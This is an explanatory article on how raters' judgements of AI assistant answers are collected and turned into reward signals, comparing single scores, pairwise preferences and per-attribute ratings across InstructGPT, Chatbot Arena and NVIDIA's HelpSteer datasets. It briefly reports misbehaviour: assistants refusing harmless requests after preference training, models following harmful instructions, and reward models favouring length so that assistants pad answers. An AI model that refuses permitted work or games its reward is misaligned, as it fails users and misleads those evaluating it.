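# Collapsing response quality into one score or preference

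## What raters are asked to record

Developers of AI assistants rely on judgements of the assistants' answers to train new versions and to rank rival products. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but most requests have no such test, so a rater has to read the answer and judge its quality. The rater may be a paid annotator, an ordinary user or an AI grader, which is a language model that rates or compares responses in place of a person. Developers usually ask for one rating of the whole answer or one choice between two answers, but an answer can be good in one respect and bad in another, such as accurate but rude. These respects are called dimensions of quality, and common ones include correctness, helpfulness, tone, safety and honesty.

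Researchers disagree about how to handle conflicts between dimensions of quality. Some ask for a single overall judgement and let the rater weigh the dimensions. Others ask for a score on each dimension and combine the scores with a formula that anyone can inspect. Still others treat certain dimensions, most often safety, as requirements, so that warmth or detail can't make up for a failure on them.

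### How a judgement reaches the assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure that much later work builds on, which OpenAI used to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several responses to the same prompt, and a second model, called the reward model, learned to predict those rankings. It takes in a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Finally, the assistant answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it towards answers with a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier version. These prompts had no human labels, so in this step the contractors' judgement influenced the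 assistant only through what the reward model had learned from their rankings.

A rater may be asked for a Likert rating, which is a score on a short ordered scale such as 0 to 4 or 1 to 7. The scale is named after the psychologist Rensis Likert, who introduced it in 1932. A pairwise preference records which of two responses to the same prompt the rater thinks is better, and sometimes how much better. Either can serve as an overall judgement that takes every dimension into account. An attribute rating is a score for one named dimension. It is useful only if raters can judge that dimension separately from their general impression of the response. Psychologists call the influence of that impression on other scores the halo effect.

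Developers also put comparisons on Likert scales. In *Lecture 8* of a course on these training methods, Lambert gives two examples: a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work on Claude, which has no midpoint, so the rater must pick a side. Most teams then discard the strength of the preference. According to Lambert in the course textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, even the eight-point answers are reduced to better or worse before they reach the reward model, and ratings of single responses mostly serve as side information.

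The discarded strength ratings do seem to carry some information, at least about how firm each choice was. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, participants judged 75 pairs a second time and chose the same side in 68.0% of them. They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those marked "slightly better". With so few pairs the gap is only suggestive, but the researchers acted on it by testing their models on the "much better" pairs alone.

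### Two answers about a painkiller

Suppose a user writes: "I'm on warfarin and my back is killing me. Can I take ibuprofen for a few days?" Warfarin slows blood clotting. Britain's NHS tells patients not to combine it with ibuprofen unless a doctor has agreed, because the two together make bleeding more likely (*Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*). Paracetamol is safe at the lowest dose that controls the pain.

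Answer A expresses sympathy, explains how ibuprofen eases back pain, gives a dose and timetable, suggests heat and gentle stretching, and lists the signs that call for a doctor. It also assures the user that a few days of ibuprofen will not interfere with warfarin. Answer B reads in full: "No. Ibuprofen with warfarin raises your risk of bleeding. Take paracetamol, lowest dose that works."

A careful rater who scores both answers from 0 to 4 might fill in the form like this:

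| Dimension | Answer A (warm, complete, dangerous) | Answer B (curt, correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 4 |
| Helpfulness | 4 | 2 |
| Tone | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 0 | 4 |
| Honesty | 2 | 4 |
| Total out of 20 | 11 | 15 |

Helpfulness here means how fully and usably an answer responds to the request. The correctness score covers whether the answer is true. If dangerous advice counted as unhelpful by definition, A's helpfulness score would drop from 4 to 0 or 1, so a project has to settle the definition before rating starts. A gets a 2 for honesty because it presents a guess with complete confidence, though nothing in it looks like an attempt to deceive.

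If the form instead asks for a single overall rating, a rater who weighs the five dimensions equally gets averages of 2.2 for A and 3.0 for B, and writes down 2 and 3. The order is right, but the 2 no longer shows that following A could put the user in hospital. A vague, harmless answer that scored 2 on every dimension would get the same rating. The form also doesn't record the weights. A rater who counts helpfulness and tone double gets 19 points for A and 18 for B, which reverses the order, and nobody who reads the form afterwards can tell that the reversal came from the weights rather than a different view of the facts.

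A choice contains less information, because the rater records only "B is better". The record would be the same if A had been accurate and merely long-winded. A rater who knows nothing about warfarin might well choose A, since everything they can see favors it, and the record "A is better" would not show the mistake behind it.

### From choices to scores

Training needs numbers, and a pile of choices has to yield them. The standard method is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every response gets a score *s*, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

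P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

When two answers have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of picking either one. If a reward model scores answer B at 1.5 and answer A at 0.5, the difference of 1 gives a 73% chance that a rater picks B. A difference of 2 would raise that chance to 88%.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded choices become more probable. The loss on one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model gave B a probability of 0.73, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, when the rater chose B. It rises to −ln 0.27, or 1.31, when the rater chose A, and the correction is larger. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on differences in reward.

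With many raters per pair, the fitted probability matches the share of raters who made each choice. If 73 out of 100 choose B, the best-fitting score gap is ln(73/27), or about 1. The gap therefore measures how reliably people choose B, which can differ from how much better B is. If nearly everyone prefers the slightly clearer of two sentences, the gap is large. If raters split evenly over the warfarin answers because half of them miss the error, the gap is zero.

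The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change its predictions. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they shifted the scores so that the answers written by contractors averaged 0.

In regression on ratings, the rater scores each response by itself, and the reward model learns to predict that score, with squared error as its loss. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained both regression and Bradley–Terry reward models on the same prompts and responses from HelpSteer2, a dataset with five attribute ratings for every response. Their regression scores kept the meaning of the 0 to 4 scale, on which 4 is perfectly helpful and 0 is not helpful. Their best Bradley–Terry model gave scores between −33.50 and 2.654 on a standard set of test responses, and such scores are meaningful only in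 comparison with those of other responses to the same prompt. A developer can therefore use regression scores, but not Bradley–Terry scores, to discard every answer below a fixed standard.

How much information regression preserves depends on what the rater recorded. If a reward model predicts 2 for answer A and the rater recorded only the overall rating of 2, the error is zero and training on A changes nothing. If the rater instead recorded the five attribute ratings and the model predicts 2 for each, the squared errors are 1 for correctness, 4 each for helpfulness, tone and safety, and 0 for honesty, for a total of 13. Training then lowers the safety prediction and raises the tone prediction.

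Two answers often get the same score on a coarse rating scale. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate both responses and then choose between them. Annotators could pick one of three strengths of preference for either response or mark neither as valid, but they could not declare a tie. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, the annotators still showed a consistent preference. Some of those preferences may reflect finer differences in helpfulness and others a different dimension, but the two cannot be told apart from this figure alone. In one version of the Bradley–Terry loss, the team also multiplied each comparison by the strength of the preference, so that "much better" counted three times as much as "slightly better".

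Public leaderboards apply the same formula to whole models. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where visitors type any prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, or choose "tie" or "both are bad". The designers asked for votes because they doubted they could get so many strangers to follow one rubric, a written list of scoring criteria. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes on some 50 models, and they ranked each model by a single Bradley–Terry coefficient. The site, now called Arena, still ranks models this way. According to its *FAQ*, it counts only votes cast while the models are anonymous.

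*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) distinguishes the use of these models in leaderboards from their use in training. A leaderboard estimates the strength of a fixed set of contestants, each compared thousands of times, whereas a reward model has to predict scores for responses that nobody has compared. In the InstructGPT data, each response was compared with at most eight others, and most comparisons were judged by only one contractor, so the reward model had to use similar prompts and responses to estimate the odds that one response would be preferred to another.

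### The InstructGPT instructions of 2022

OpenAI's labelling instructions and interface, which Ouyang and colleagues partly reproduce in their appendix, combined all of these forms. For each response, the contractor first rated overall quality from 1 (worst) to 7 (best), then answered eleven yes-or-no questions. These included whether the response failed to follow the instruction, was inappropriate for a customer assistant, made up facts, contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected class, gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgement. An earlier version also asked whether a response was "potentially harmful", but the team dropped the question because contractors had to guess too much about how customers would use the text.

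After the last response, the contractor ranked all the responses from best to worst on a second page, and was encouraged to declare ties between those of similar quality. Each ranking in the reward model's data covered four to nine responses, which gave 6 to 36 pairs, so ranking was a quick way to collect comparisons. The reward model was trained on these pairs, excluding ties, while the 1 to 7 ratings and the flags were used to evaluate finished models. If a contractor flagged a response for harmful advice but still ranked it first, the reward model would be trained on the ranking and not the flag.

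The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. The rankings do not show how much of the disagreement came from mistakes and how much from raters weighing truth against helpfulness differently.

OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The team explained that these two were "what we really care about", but that training for them meant deciding when a model should refuse a request. Acceptable risk differs between applications, and a model might overgeneralize and refuse innocent requests.

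The instructions for the final evaluations include an exception to the new order. A contractor should rate the more helpful response higher only if it is much more helpful, it is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is outside "high stakes" domains such as loan applications, therapy, and medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, the contractor should ask which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

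Answer A meets the first of these conditions but fails the other two, since its error is serious and the question is medical, so Answer B should rank higher. Under the earlier order, a contractor who took helpfulness to mean completeness could have ranked A first in good faith, and the team trained the reward model on rankings from that earlier phase. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps the greatest limitation of their finished models is that the models mostly follow the user's instruction even when doing so could cause harm. One would expect this from labels that put helpfulness first, although the team left training under the reversed order to later work.

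## The case for one overall judgement

Supporters of a single overall judgement argue that most people can say which of two answers is better, even though nobody can specify in advance how much each dimension should count. They also argue that comparing two answers is easier than scoring each on an absolute scale, and that a form with many scales takes time and attention.

### Weights that change with the request

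How much a dimension matters depends on what the user asked for. Wang and colleagues gave annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, the dataset with both ratings and choices for the same responses, a sample prompt that asks for four ways to increase oxygen emissions, labelled with lower-case letters starting from D. One of the two answers uses capitals. Capitals would hardly matter in most lists, but here they break an explicit instruction, and the sample explanation gives them as the first reason why the other answer is "much better". A formula with a small fixed weight for formatting would barely lower the answer's score for this mistake.

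Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a larger successor dataset in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Its guidelines tell annotators to consider the overall impact of errors rather than their number. Suppose a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other names England and gets both right. Annotators should prefer the first answer, although it has more errors, because the user wanted to know the winner. They could record the same verdict on a good correctness scale, so this example is a better argument against counting errors than against attribute ratings.

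*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic project that relied on raters' intuition. The researchers expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". At each turn of a conversation with a model, crowdworkers chose between two possible responses. The researchers mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, hoping that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as useful as a smaller dataset with more checking.

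The crowdworkers' choices were noisy. Bai and colleagues later found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, and that the workers often preferred responses containing dead links, although the instructions said that "lying isn't helpful". Intuition works poorly for flaws that people notice only if they check. The choices were still useful, because reward models trained on them did far better than plain language models on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

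The project did, however, collect separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. In some conversations, workers asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest response. In others, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behavior and chose the more harmful response, which the researchers then treated as the worse one. The researchers never asked workers to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of choice did much worse than chance on the other, and the team solved this by training on a mixture. The balance between the two goals therefore depended partly on the proportions of the mixture, though less so for larger models. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the dataset, cites later work that linked training on these preferences to refusals of harmless requests. The project supports trusting raters to interpret a broad concept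 such as helpfulness, but it did not test whether they can balance that concept against safety.

### Comparing instead of scoring

The theory of pairwise comparison comes from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone showed how to build a measuring scale from repeated choices of "better" or "worse", with no ties. Thurstone started from the observation that the same person, comparing the same two samples of handwriting on different days, does not always choose the same one. He assumed that the perceived quality of each sample varies around a typical value, and used the frequency of each choice to work out how far apart the typical values are:

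S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the scale values of the two samples, and σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much each one's perceived quality varies. x₁₂ is the share of choices for sample 1 converted into standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. r is the correlation between the two variations within a single comparison. In the simplest version, r is zero, both samples vary equally and their common σ is the unit of measurement, which reduces the formula to S₁ − S₂ = 1.41x₁₂. If judges choose sample 1 in 73% of comparisons, the gap is about 0.87 units. The Bradley–Terry model also estimates scale values from choices, but uses a logistic curve instead of the normal one.

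The correlation r helps explain the appeal of comparisons. A judge in a generous mood sees both samples as slightly better than usual, and the two shifts largely cancel when the judge chooses between them. On a 0 to 4 scale, the same mood would raise both scores. Comparisons also remove differences in severity, a rater's tendency to score everything higher or lower than other raters do. But they can introduce other distortions. Thurstone noted that an unusually fine sample can make its rival look worse, although he expected this effect to be slight for complex material such as handwriting. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may favor what they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

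Thurstone's theory allows for a scale of overall quality. It requires researchers to specify what they are comparing, and "excellence" is one of his examples. But he warned that pooling the choices of many judges is safe only if the group is not split by prejudices for or against particular elements of the sample. A group would be split in this way if some raters put accuracy first and others put warmth first.

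Researchers can look for this problem in the data. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone later described his unit of measurement as "frankly subjective" but noted that the method allows checks of internal consistency. In the simplest version of the method, if 69% of judges prefer A to B and 69% prefer B to C, then about 84% should prefer A to C. A very different result would suggest that the judges are not using one common scale.

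Education researchers have revived the method under the name comparative judgement. As *Comparative judgement in education research* explains, a teacher might see two pieces of writing and decide which is better, and the researchers then fit a Bradley–Terry model to many such decisions. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed scale separation reliability in 101 datasets of this kind. This measure estimates how much of the variation in the final scores reflects real differences between the pieces rather than noise. They concluded that ten comparisons per piece are generally enough, and that researchers should aim for a reliability of 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7. RM Compare's *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar*, a blog post from a company that sells software for the method, puts earlier guidance at roughly 26 to 37 comparisons per piece for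 a reliability near 0.90.

This reliability figure can be too high. *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* lists several causes from earlier research, including raters applying different standards. An overall judgement is especially prone to this problem because it lets each rater decide how much each quality counts. The same study used simulations to set a guideline of 41 comparisons per piece, though that number depends partly on the simulation conditions.

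The figures from education also describe scores that combine many comparisons with different rivals. In HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five annotators compare each response with only one other. Public leaderboards, where people cast thousands of votes comparing each model with many others, resemble the classroom studies much more than the data used to train reward models does.

### The length of the form

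The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines show how much work a detailed form involves. For each pair of responses, an annotator gives ten ratings, five per response, and considers 24 checkboxes for faults such as missing information or repetition. The annotator also writes two explanations of 50 to 250 words each to justify the helpfulness ratings, then chooses between the responses and gives a reason in 10 to 50 words. Asking for only the choice and the reason would cut the writing from 110–550 words to 10–50.

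The ratings also need careful thought. The guidelines define five levels for each of the five scales. The verbosity score depends on the request, so two responses of the same length can deserve different scores. A project that dropped the scales could spend the money saved on more pairs, more annotators per pair or more fact-checking.

Asking for only one overall judgement may save less time than the length of a form with several scales suggests. Annotators have to read both responses and check their claims before making any sound judgement, and for a difficult question this may take longer than filling in the scales. Filling in some of the scales may also improve the final choice, because an annotator who has to decide whether a response contains incorrect information may look up something that a quick voter would take on trust.

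For both HelpSteer preference datasets, annotators rated the responses on five attributes before choosing between them, so neither dataset shows how well annotators choose without the scales. The preferences are easy to use, but collecting them took a lot of work, and their quality may partly depend on the earlier scoring.

### Ratings and choices for the same responses

HelpSteer2-Preference lets researchers directly compare the two kinds of data. It represents each preference as a number from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to 3 ("Response 2 is much better").

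Wang and colleagues limited how annotators could weigh the dimensions. Their guidelines put instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and required annotators to settle trade-offs in favor of the higher priority. A correct answer was supposed to count as "much better" than an incorrect one. So although Wang and colleagues collected a single judgement, they had already set part of the rule for combining the dimensions.

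Annotators' preferences between two responses had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in the responses' helpfulness ratings. In 93.4% of strong preferences, the ratings differed by 3 or 4 points on the 0 to 4 scale. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the annotators had just given the ratings themselves and had reason to stay consistent.

Wang and colleagues found that annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of equally rated pairs. They take this as evidence that choosing between responses captures finer differences than rating them on a five-point scale. That is plausible, but the guidelines told annotators to prefer the shorter answer when everything else was tied, so some of these preferences may reflect that rule.

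The team then trained reward models on the different kinds of data, starting each time from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the chosen response higher. The overall result is the average of four categories, of which Chat-Hard requires the finest distinctions between answers.

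| Training data | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five attribute ratings | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Helpfulness rating only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences weighted by strength | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The model trained on helpfulness alone beat the model trained on all five attributes by 0.6 points. It was also simpler to use, since it gave one score instead of five that had to be combined. But the gap is small and comes mostly from the Chat category, and the five-attribute model did better on Chat-Hard by 1.3 points. The five-attribute model's overall score of 92.4 also depends on how its five ratings were weighted, so it doesn't reflect only the information in those ratings.

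RewardBench itself suits a single score because it records one preferred response for each prompt and gives no credit for recognising why that response is better. A model that could distinguish a rude answer from a false one would score no higher unless this also helped it pick the preferred response. HelpSteer3-Preference later stopped using RewardBench, partly because the best models scored above 95% and partly because some items revealed which response was preferred. In some mathematics items, for instance, the chosen response put its result in a box and the rejected one put it after the heading "# Answer".

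Wang and colleagues concluded that ratings and preferences perform about equally well and complement each other. The best-scoring model in the table learned from helpfulness ratings first and then from preferences. This supports collecting two kinds of overall judgement, a rating and a choice, but is little evidence for or against collecting separate ratings of correctness or clarity.

Overall judgements can improve an assistant. A further adjustment raised the best reward model's score to 94.1, and the team then used that model to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. After training, Llama's score on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, rose from 55.7 to 85.0. An AI grader scores Arena Hard by comparing whole answers, so this is again a test of overall preference. The average length of Llama's answers on another test grew from 1,729 to 2,200 characters.

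### HelpSteer3-Preference and its written reasons

HelpSteer3-Preference contains 40,476 pairs, more than four times as many as its predecessor. More than 6,400 annotators worked on general requests, science and engineering, programming, and 13 languages other than English. Annotators needed relevant degrees for the science questions and work experience in software engineering for the code. Each pair has an overall preference and a short written reason, but no attribute ratings.

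The guidelines tie the preference closely to the annotator's own helpfulness rating. A "slightly better" response should score at most one point more for helpfulness, and a "much better" one at least two. The guidelines define helpfulness as an overall score that takes the other four scales into account, so correctness and clarity affect the preference mostly through that rating.

The written reasons preserve some of what the preference leaves out. Wang and colleagues searched them for words associated with each attribute and found words about correctness in 49.4% of the HelpSteer3-Preference reasons, coherence in 49.5%, verbosity in 31.2% and complexity in 9.2%. Correctness came up more often in the science and engineering questions, at 62.4%. These shares are rough. The original keyword count found correctness in 12.9% of the HelpSteer2-Preference reasons, while the count in the later paper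 found it in 67.7%. Longer reasons also mention more attributes, and the HelpSteer2-Preference reasons averaged 483 characters, compared with 215 in HelpSteer3-Preference.

An annotator's written reason tends to record only what decided the choice. For the two answers about ibuprofen and warfarin, an annotator might write that Answer B is much better because Answer A wrongly denies a dangerous interaction. A reader would learn that B won on correctness and safety, but not that B was curt or that A was kind and thorough. The note would not help a developer who wanted to improve B's tone.

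In practice, this pair would not be in the dataset. Under the guidelines, annotators had to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, and the team removed unsafe content. HelpSteer2-Preference also excludes unsafe prompts and responses. The two datasets therefore provide little evidence about overall judgements when a helpful answer could do serious harm.

Training reward models on written justifications has not yet improved them. In the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments, a model trained to write a full justification before naming the better response scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while one trained to name the better response alone scored 90.0. Wang and colleagues caution that they had only about 6,600 training examples, written in free-form prose. More data or a stricter format could change the result.

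The preferences in HelpSteer3-Preference produced strong reward models. One trained on the English data scored 73.7% on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct responses from incorrect ones. The best earlier reward model had scored 64.3%. A model trained on the multilingual data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, up from 70.1%. RM-Bench creates bad answers by inserting errors into good ones, and it varies their length and formatting separately, so it shows how a reward model behaves when correctness and style conflict.

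The English model was strongly biased towards longer answers. When both answers were concise, it ranked the correct one higher 84.6% of the time, but this fell to 59.8% when the incorrect answer was longer. The multilingual model, which was also trained on overall preferences, fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%, so a single judgement does not have to produce such a strong bias.

The programming data caused a different problem. Annotators had to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, and a model trained only on their preferences scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The team attributes this to the benchmark rewarding only correctness. The annotators' standard may well be better for everyday programming, but a developer cannot tell whether code works from a score that also reflects its comments and style.

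### How far raters agree

Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference after filtering the data. Weighted kappa measures agreement between raters, corrected for chance, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Because the figure describes only the filtered data, it is weaker evidence than it appears that people can make overall judgements reliably.

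HelpSteer2-Preference shows how much filtering can raise measured agreement between annotators. The annotators' raw choices had a kappa of 0.489, which Wang and colleagues call moderate. For each pair, the team kept the three choices closest to one another and dropped the 10% of pairs in which even those three were more than two points apart. Kappa rose to 0.843. They then dropped the 22% of remaining pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, and kappa reached 0.878. This left 7,118 pairs.

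Keeping only the three closest of up to five choices would raise the measured agreement even if everyone chose at random. The filtered figure is useful for training on the remaining pairs, because it suggests that their labels are fairly stable. But 0.489 is the better estimate of how often two annotators would agree on a new pair.

The team also compares its final kappa of 0.878 for preferences with 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2. Both datasets had outliers removed, but the preferences had a further advantage because every pair with an average near zero was dropped. The preference kappa from before that step, 0.843, is a fairer comparison. It is still higher than the kappa for ratings, but by a smaller margin, and the two use different scales.

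Removing disputed pairs also changes what can be learned from the data. If two annotators find one response slightly better and a third finds the other slightly better, the average rounds to zero and the pair is dropped from training. Some of these disputes probably come from mistakes or differences in taste. Others may arise because annotators saw the same strengths and weaknesses but weighed them differently, and a single overall judgement is hardest to interpret in those cases.

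## The case for rating each attribute separately

A recorded preference shows which answer won but not why, so a reward model has to infer the reason from what the winning answers have in common. Supporters of separate ratings worry that it will often infer the wrong one. Longer answers tend to be more helpful because they have room for more relevant information, so a reward model trained only on preferences can learn to reward length itself. An assistant trained on its scores then learns to pad its answers. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, call reliance on unexplained preferences "intellectually unsatisfying" and wasteful of data and computing power. They prefer to identify what makes an answer helpful and ask raters about each attribute.

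Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) also argue in *SteerLM* that rating attributes separately gives developers more control. People want different things from an assistant in different settings, but a single reward fixes one mixture of attributes for everybody. For example, a game studio may want a villain who insults the player, while a bank would not want its assistant to insult customers. If the training data record rudeness and humor separately, a developer can adjust one without changing the other.

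### The five HelpSteer scales

Both papers come from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The team built HelpSteer after finding problems with Open Assistant, a set of conversations written and rated by volunteers for quality, creativity and humor, among other things. Models trained on it sometimes made factual errors, contradicted themselves or rambled, and they did poorly on tasks with a long reference text, such as summarising a document. Creativity and humor were also of limited use as measures of helpfulness, because a joke can improve a story but spoil a business letter.

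For the new dataset, the team gathered 10,459 prompts, about half from the data-labelling company Scale AI and the rest from templates. One of NVIDIA's own models wrote four responses to each. About 200 annotators in the United States, who had taken a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses, then scored the responses on five attributes. After quality checks, 37,120 rated responses remained. Each scale runs from 0 to 4, and the guidelines describe every level. The two ends are roughly as follows:

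| Attribute | 0 | 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Useless; misses the essence of the request | Extremely helpful and in the spirit of the request |
| Correctness | Entirely false, or doesn't attempt the task | No errors and no necessary detail missing |
| Coherence | Incomprehensible | Clear and consistent throughout |
| Complexity | Language that a child could understand | Specialist language that an expert might use |
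| Verbosity | As short as it can be | Particularly long or detailed for what the user asked |

Only the first three scales measure quality. The best scores for complexity and verbosity depend on the reader, so a 4 for complexity is good in a reply to a physicist but bad in a reply to a child. Correctness covers both truth and completeness, so a response that leaves out something important loses points even if everything in it is true.

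One worked example for annotators asks for a two-sentence summary of a paragraph about blue light and eye damage. The first response copies the paragraph's opening sentence. It gets 0 for helpfulness and 1 for correctness, but 4 for coherence, because the copied sentence is clear. Two proper summaries get 4 on all three scales and differ only in complexity, at 3 and 2. Recording only the overall winner would show that a summary beat the copied sentence, but not that the copied sentence was well written and lost because it didn't do the task.

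Annotators rated each response on its own. Wang and colleagues argue that this scales better than comparison, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of responses. The saving is smaller than this suggests, because a single ranking yields every pair at once, as it did for InstructGPT, while four HelpSteer responses require 20 scores. Rating responses separately does make it easy to add a new response later without revisiting the old ones.

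### What HelpSteer2 changed

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept HelpSteer's five scales but used different prompts and responses. More than 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their conversations with ChatGPT, and about 29% of the samples continued a conversation of several turns. The responses came from a wider range of models, except for about 6% that people wrote. The dataset is smaller than HelpSteer, with 10,681 prompts and two responses to each.

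In HelpSteer, one annotator scored each response. HelpSteer2 used at least three, and added two more if the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. The team hired about 1,000 annotators, kept the three ratings of each response that agreed best, and removed about 10% of the samples where annotators still disagreed too much about helpfulness. In total, the team and Scale AI discarded about half of all annotations. Agreement rose, as one would expect after such filtering.

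HelpSteer2's annotators also rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other. The team found that this gave better calibrated scores, because an annotator who thought one response was much better than the other could make the scores reflect that. This brings back some of the benefit of comparison, so a HelpSteer2 rating is no longer a fully independent judgement of one response.

The guidelines added checkboxes for faults. Under correctness, annotators could mark incorrect information, irrelevant information, missing key information or a false premise in the request. Under coherence, they could mark repetition, contradictions or changes of style. They also rated their confidence about correctness, choosing "not confident" only when they couldn't verify the key information. An annotator who knows nothing about warfarin could therefore report that, whereas a simple choice between two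 answers wouldn't show it.

A sample item shows that a more verbose reply can be rated less helpful. The user supplies a paragraph about a song and asks whether it contains religious comments, "Yes or No". The reply "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity, while a full sentence with the same content gets 3 and 2. Both get 4 for correctness.

Wang and colleagues partly credit the extra information in the ratings for their reward model's success. Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 88.8 on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2, against 73.9 after training on Anthropic's preference data. But the same model scored only 66.1 after training on the original HelpSteer, which has the same five attributes and more rated responses, so the attributes alone can't explain the high score. HelpSteer2's new prompts, stronger responses and additional annotators must account for much of it, and the comparison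 can't separate their effects.

The team also argues that a reward model that has to predict verbosity can separate length from quality. But its helpfulness predictions will still favor length if annotators give long answers higher helpfulness scores. The argument depends on annotators not being swayed by length, and in HelpSteer2 the helpfulness and verbosity scores are almost uncorrelated. A developer can also penalize verbosity when combining the scores.

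### From five scores to one reward

The HelpSteer2 reward model is a regression model with five outputs, one for each attribute. Most training methods need a single reward, however, so the team published a combination rule for the 70B model:

reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence + 0.55 × complexity − 0.4 × verbosity

In the model's documentation, *Llama3 70B SteerLM RM*, NVIDIA recommends a weighted sum to anyone who wants a conventional reward model with one score.

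Suppose a user asks how hot the oven should be for roast potatoes. The short answer gives a temperature and a cooking time. The long answer gives the same facts, then discusses varieties, oils, seasoning and the history of the dish. A rater finds both entirely correct and clear, and the long one a little more helpful:

| Attribute | Weight | Short answer: rating | Short answer: points | Long answer: rating | Long answer: points |
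|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 3 | 1.95 | 4 | 2.60 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 4 | 3.20 | 4 | 3.20 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 4 | 1.80 | 4 | 1.80 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | 0 | 0.00 | 4 | −1.60 |
| Reward | | | 6.95 | | 6.55 |

The short answer scores higher because the long one gains 1.2 points for helpfulness and complexity but loses 1.6 for verbosity. If the rater had given the long answer a moderate 3 for verbosity, the two rewards would have been equal.

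Wang and colleagues used the full formula to test the reward model on RewardBench, but kept only the terms for helpfulness, correctness and coherence when they trained an assistant with reinforcement learning. Under that shorter formula, the long answer about potatoes scores higher, by 7.60 to 6.95. The negative weight on verbosity therefore played no part in training the assistant, which is surprising because concern about length is prominent in the case for separate ratings.

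One advantage of publishing a formula is that people can criticize it. The weight on complexity, for example, is clearly open to question. A response in expert language can score up to 2.2 points higher than one in language a child could follow, even when the user is a child, whereas two more points of correctness add only 1.6.

The team chose the weights by searching for the values that gave the best results on RewardBench, so overall preferences, not a considered view of what matters in an answer, decided how much each rating should count. RewardBench was also the benchmark on which the team reported its results. With only five weights to adjust, this probably didn't inflate the score by much, but it makes the weights harder to defend as a statement of values.

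A similar search for NVIDIA's larger reward model, with 340 billion parameters, cut the weight on helpfulness to 0.3 and left correctness at 0.74. The two ratings are so closely correlated in HelpSteer2 that a search can move weight between them with little effect on which answer scores higher, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that helpfulness is less important in one model than in the other.

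### SteerLM and requested scores

A weighted sum of attribute ratings is still one number for the assistant to maximise. SteerLM avoids the sum by training a model to write responses that match the attribute scores a user or developer requests.

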